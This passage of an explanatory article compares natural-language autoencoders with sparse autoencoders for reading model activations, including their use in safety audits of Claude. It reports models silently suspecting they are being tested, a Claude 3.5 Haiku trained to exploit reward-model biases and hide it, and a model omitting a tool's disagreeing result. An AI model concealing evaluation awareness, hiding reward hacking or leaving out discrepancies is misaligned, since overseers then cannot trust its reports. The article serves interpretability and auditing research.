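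Some sparse autoencoders explain a similar share, but this doesn't show which method is more complete, because the models and layers differ and the NLA doesn't account for each activation's length.

### Testing the descriptions

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a readable description, because the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs without the preparation, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for such a code in the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the reconstructions must depend mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

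The researchers also tested whether the descriptions contained information that the activation was likely to hold. Scores on five tests improved during training for three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The results therefore show that the descriptions are informative, but not that we need an NLA to get this information.

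The main weakness is that the descriptions often contain false claims. For one text about Korean historical records, the description named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about specific details, and claims that appeared at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

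The training doesn't directly penalise a false claim. If "a passage about the Louvre" leads the reconstructor close to the right activation, the verbaliser gets a good reward even if the original text never mentions the Louvre. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much individual claims matter by deleting them. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims worsened it more than deleting irrelevant ones. These differences were too noisy to show whether any one claim was true.

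A more serious problem is that the verbaliser may add an inference that the original model hasn't made. Suppose the activation contains "French city" and "famous lights", but the model hasn't yet identified the city. The verbaliser is a copy of the model and contains a lot of information about Paris, so it might write "Paris", and we would wrongly think the original model had already identified the city. A probe or an autoencoder's encoder does much simpler calculations, so it is less able to add information this way.

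A verbaliser might be able to read information that isn't stored along simple directions, which a probe or a list of features could miss.

To check whether the description reflects something the model uses, researchers can edit it. They give the original and edited versions to the reconstructor, subtract one resulting vector from the other, and steer the model with the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyme that Claude Opus 4.6 normally completed with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time. In the City of Light example, researchers could change "Paris" to "Rome" in the description and see whether the model's answer changes too.

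### Thinking about blood while writing about a sunset

An experiment on Gemma 3 27B compared written descriptions with features on the same task. The researcher told the model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated concept. For example, the model had to write "They watched the sunset from the rooftop" while thinking about blood. In other runs, the researcher told the model not to think about the concept or didn't mention it.

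The crudest measurement compared the activations with a direction for each concept, calculated by subtracting average activations. Thinking about the concept moved the activations towards its direction, but only slightly compared with their usual variation. Selected features from Gemma Scope 2 gave a much clearer result. They fired on prompts to think about the concept and almost never on prompts not to think about it.

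The NLA also separated the cases clearly. GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the concept. The averages cover eight concepts and 16 sentences.

| Instruction | Average score per token | Average of the highest score in each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the concept | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the concept | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Concept not mentioned | 0.04 | 0.2 |

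The word "blood" appears in the prompt in both of the first two cases, so its presence can't explain the difference. However, the concept was strongest at words such as "the" and "of", where "blood" could plausibly come next. When told to think about a concept, the model failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of 2,500 attempts, usually because it worked the concept into the sentence. The researcher excluded these attempts. The apparent thinking about blood may therefore partly be a tendency to write "blood" next.

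The experiment can't show whether features or descriptions were more accurate, because the automatic method for choosing features was too unreliable for overall statistics and found no suitable features for some concepts. The descriptions didn't require choosing features, but they needed a judge because they often used phrases such as "crimson stain" instead of "blood".

### Using descriptions to audit Claude

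Anthropic used NLAs in its safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One aim was to find out when the model suspected a test but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test.

By this measure, the model showed suspicion of being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, its output never mentioned the suspicion. According to the website Noqta, the rate was about 16 per cent on a test of destructive coding and 26 per cent on a coding benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent in real conversations. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate, as expected if the descriptions reflected the model's beliefs.

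The percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often the model suspects a test. In a blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected this suspicion less often than the model's answers mentioned it, probably because 50 random tokens were too few to catch a short remark in a long answer.

NLAs also helped researchers explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began writing it. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

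Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested several tools on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It had also learned to exploit many of those supposed biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting reward models.

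Noqta reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with under 3 per cent for the baselines. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but didn't reveal the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

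The comparison between NLAs and autoencoders isn't quite even. Researchers trained both on general text, but the NLA began as a copy of the model with the hidden goal, so its weights already held knowledge of the Oxford study. This helps in an audit, which aims to discover what the model knows. But it also makes a description that mentions the study weaker evidence that the activation represented the study, since the verbaliser could have supplied it from its own weights.

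### Where a list of features does better

Features have an advantage over probes when researchers don't know what to look for. In the audit, the chocolate feature appeared without anyone having to choose chocolate as a concept first. NLAs share this advantage, and in the audit they found the more important concept. The concepts a dictionary can reveal depend on its training text. In earlier auditing work at Anthropic, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on text that included the Oxford documents, but failed with one trained without them.

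Lists of features also take much less computation than descriptions when we compare many texts. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for anything much longer. An autoencoder needs only a quick calculation for each activation, and a numbered feature has the same direction every time, so we could run it on thousands of conversations and compare how often a Paris feature fires. In the Gemma experiment, the researcher measured features in all the usable sentences but ran the NLA on only a small sample.

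Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, part of the training took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, but researchers can use the finished NLA without repeating the training.

Researchers can also edit features directly, as when they swapped Texas for California in the Dallas experiment. Editing an NLA's description requires an extra step through the reconstructor, and any error there affects the result. This is a reason to prefer features to descriptions, but not to every other tool, because researchers can also edit J-lens directions directly, and in earlier comparisons written instructions often changed a model's output better than features did.

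### How the laboratories use them now

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems, with experiments to measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said one of the examples that influenced him was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested.

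The team had given research on autoencoders a lower priority earlier that year, but it still released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December, after publishing its new plan on 1 December. The release is compatible with the lower priority because a tool can be useful without being the best subject for further research. Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement that the first Gemma Scope had helped researchers study hallucinations and find secrets stored in models. The company hoped the new tools would help researchers audit AI agents and investigate jailbreaks.

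Anthropic has also continued to use autoencoders. In a June 2026 note about a new version called turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, Der, Kamath and Thompson wrote that autoencoders "have become a valuable tool". But the company's interpretability team has changed its main goal. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team once focused on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts, but by December 2026 was giving more attention to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

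Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading what a model writes. The team is therefore working on ways to monitor activations directly and to find out why models misbehave.

An investigation can combine written descriptions with autoencoder features. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. Written descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the influence of the features and found that those for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read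 the question. These features influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.
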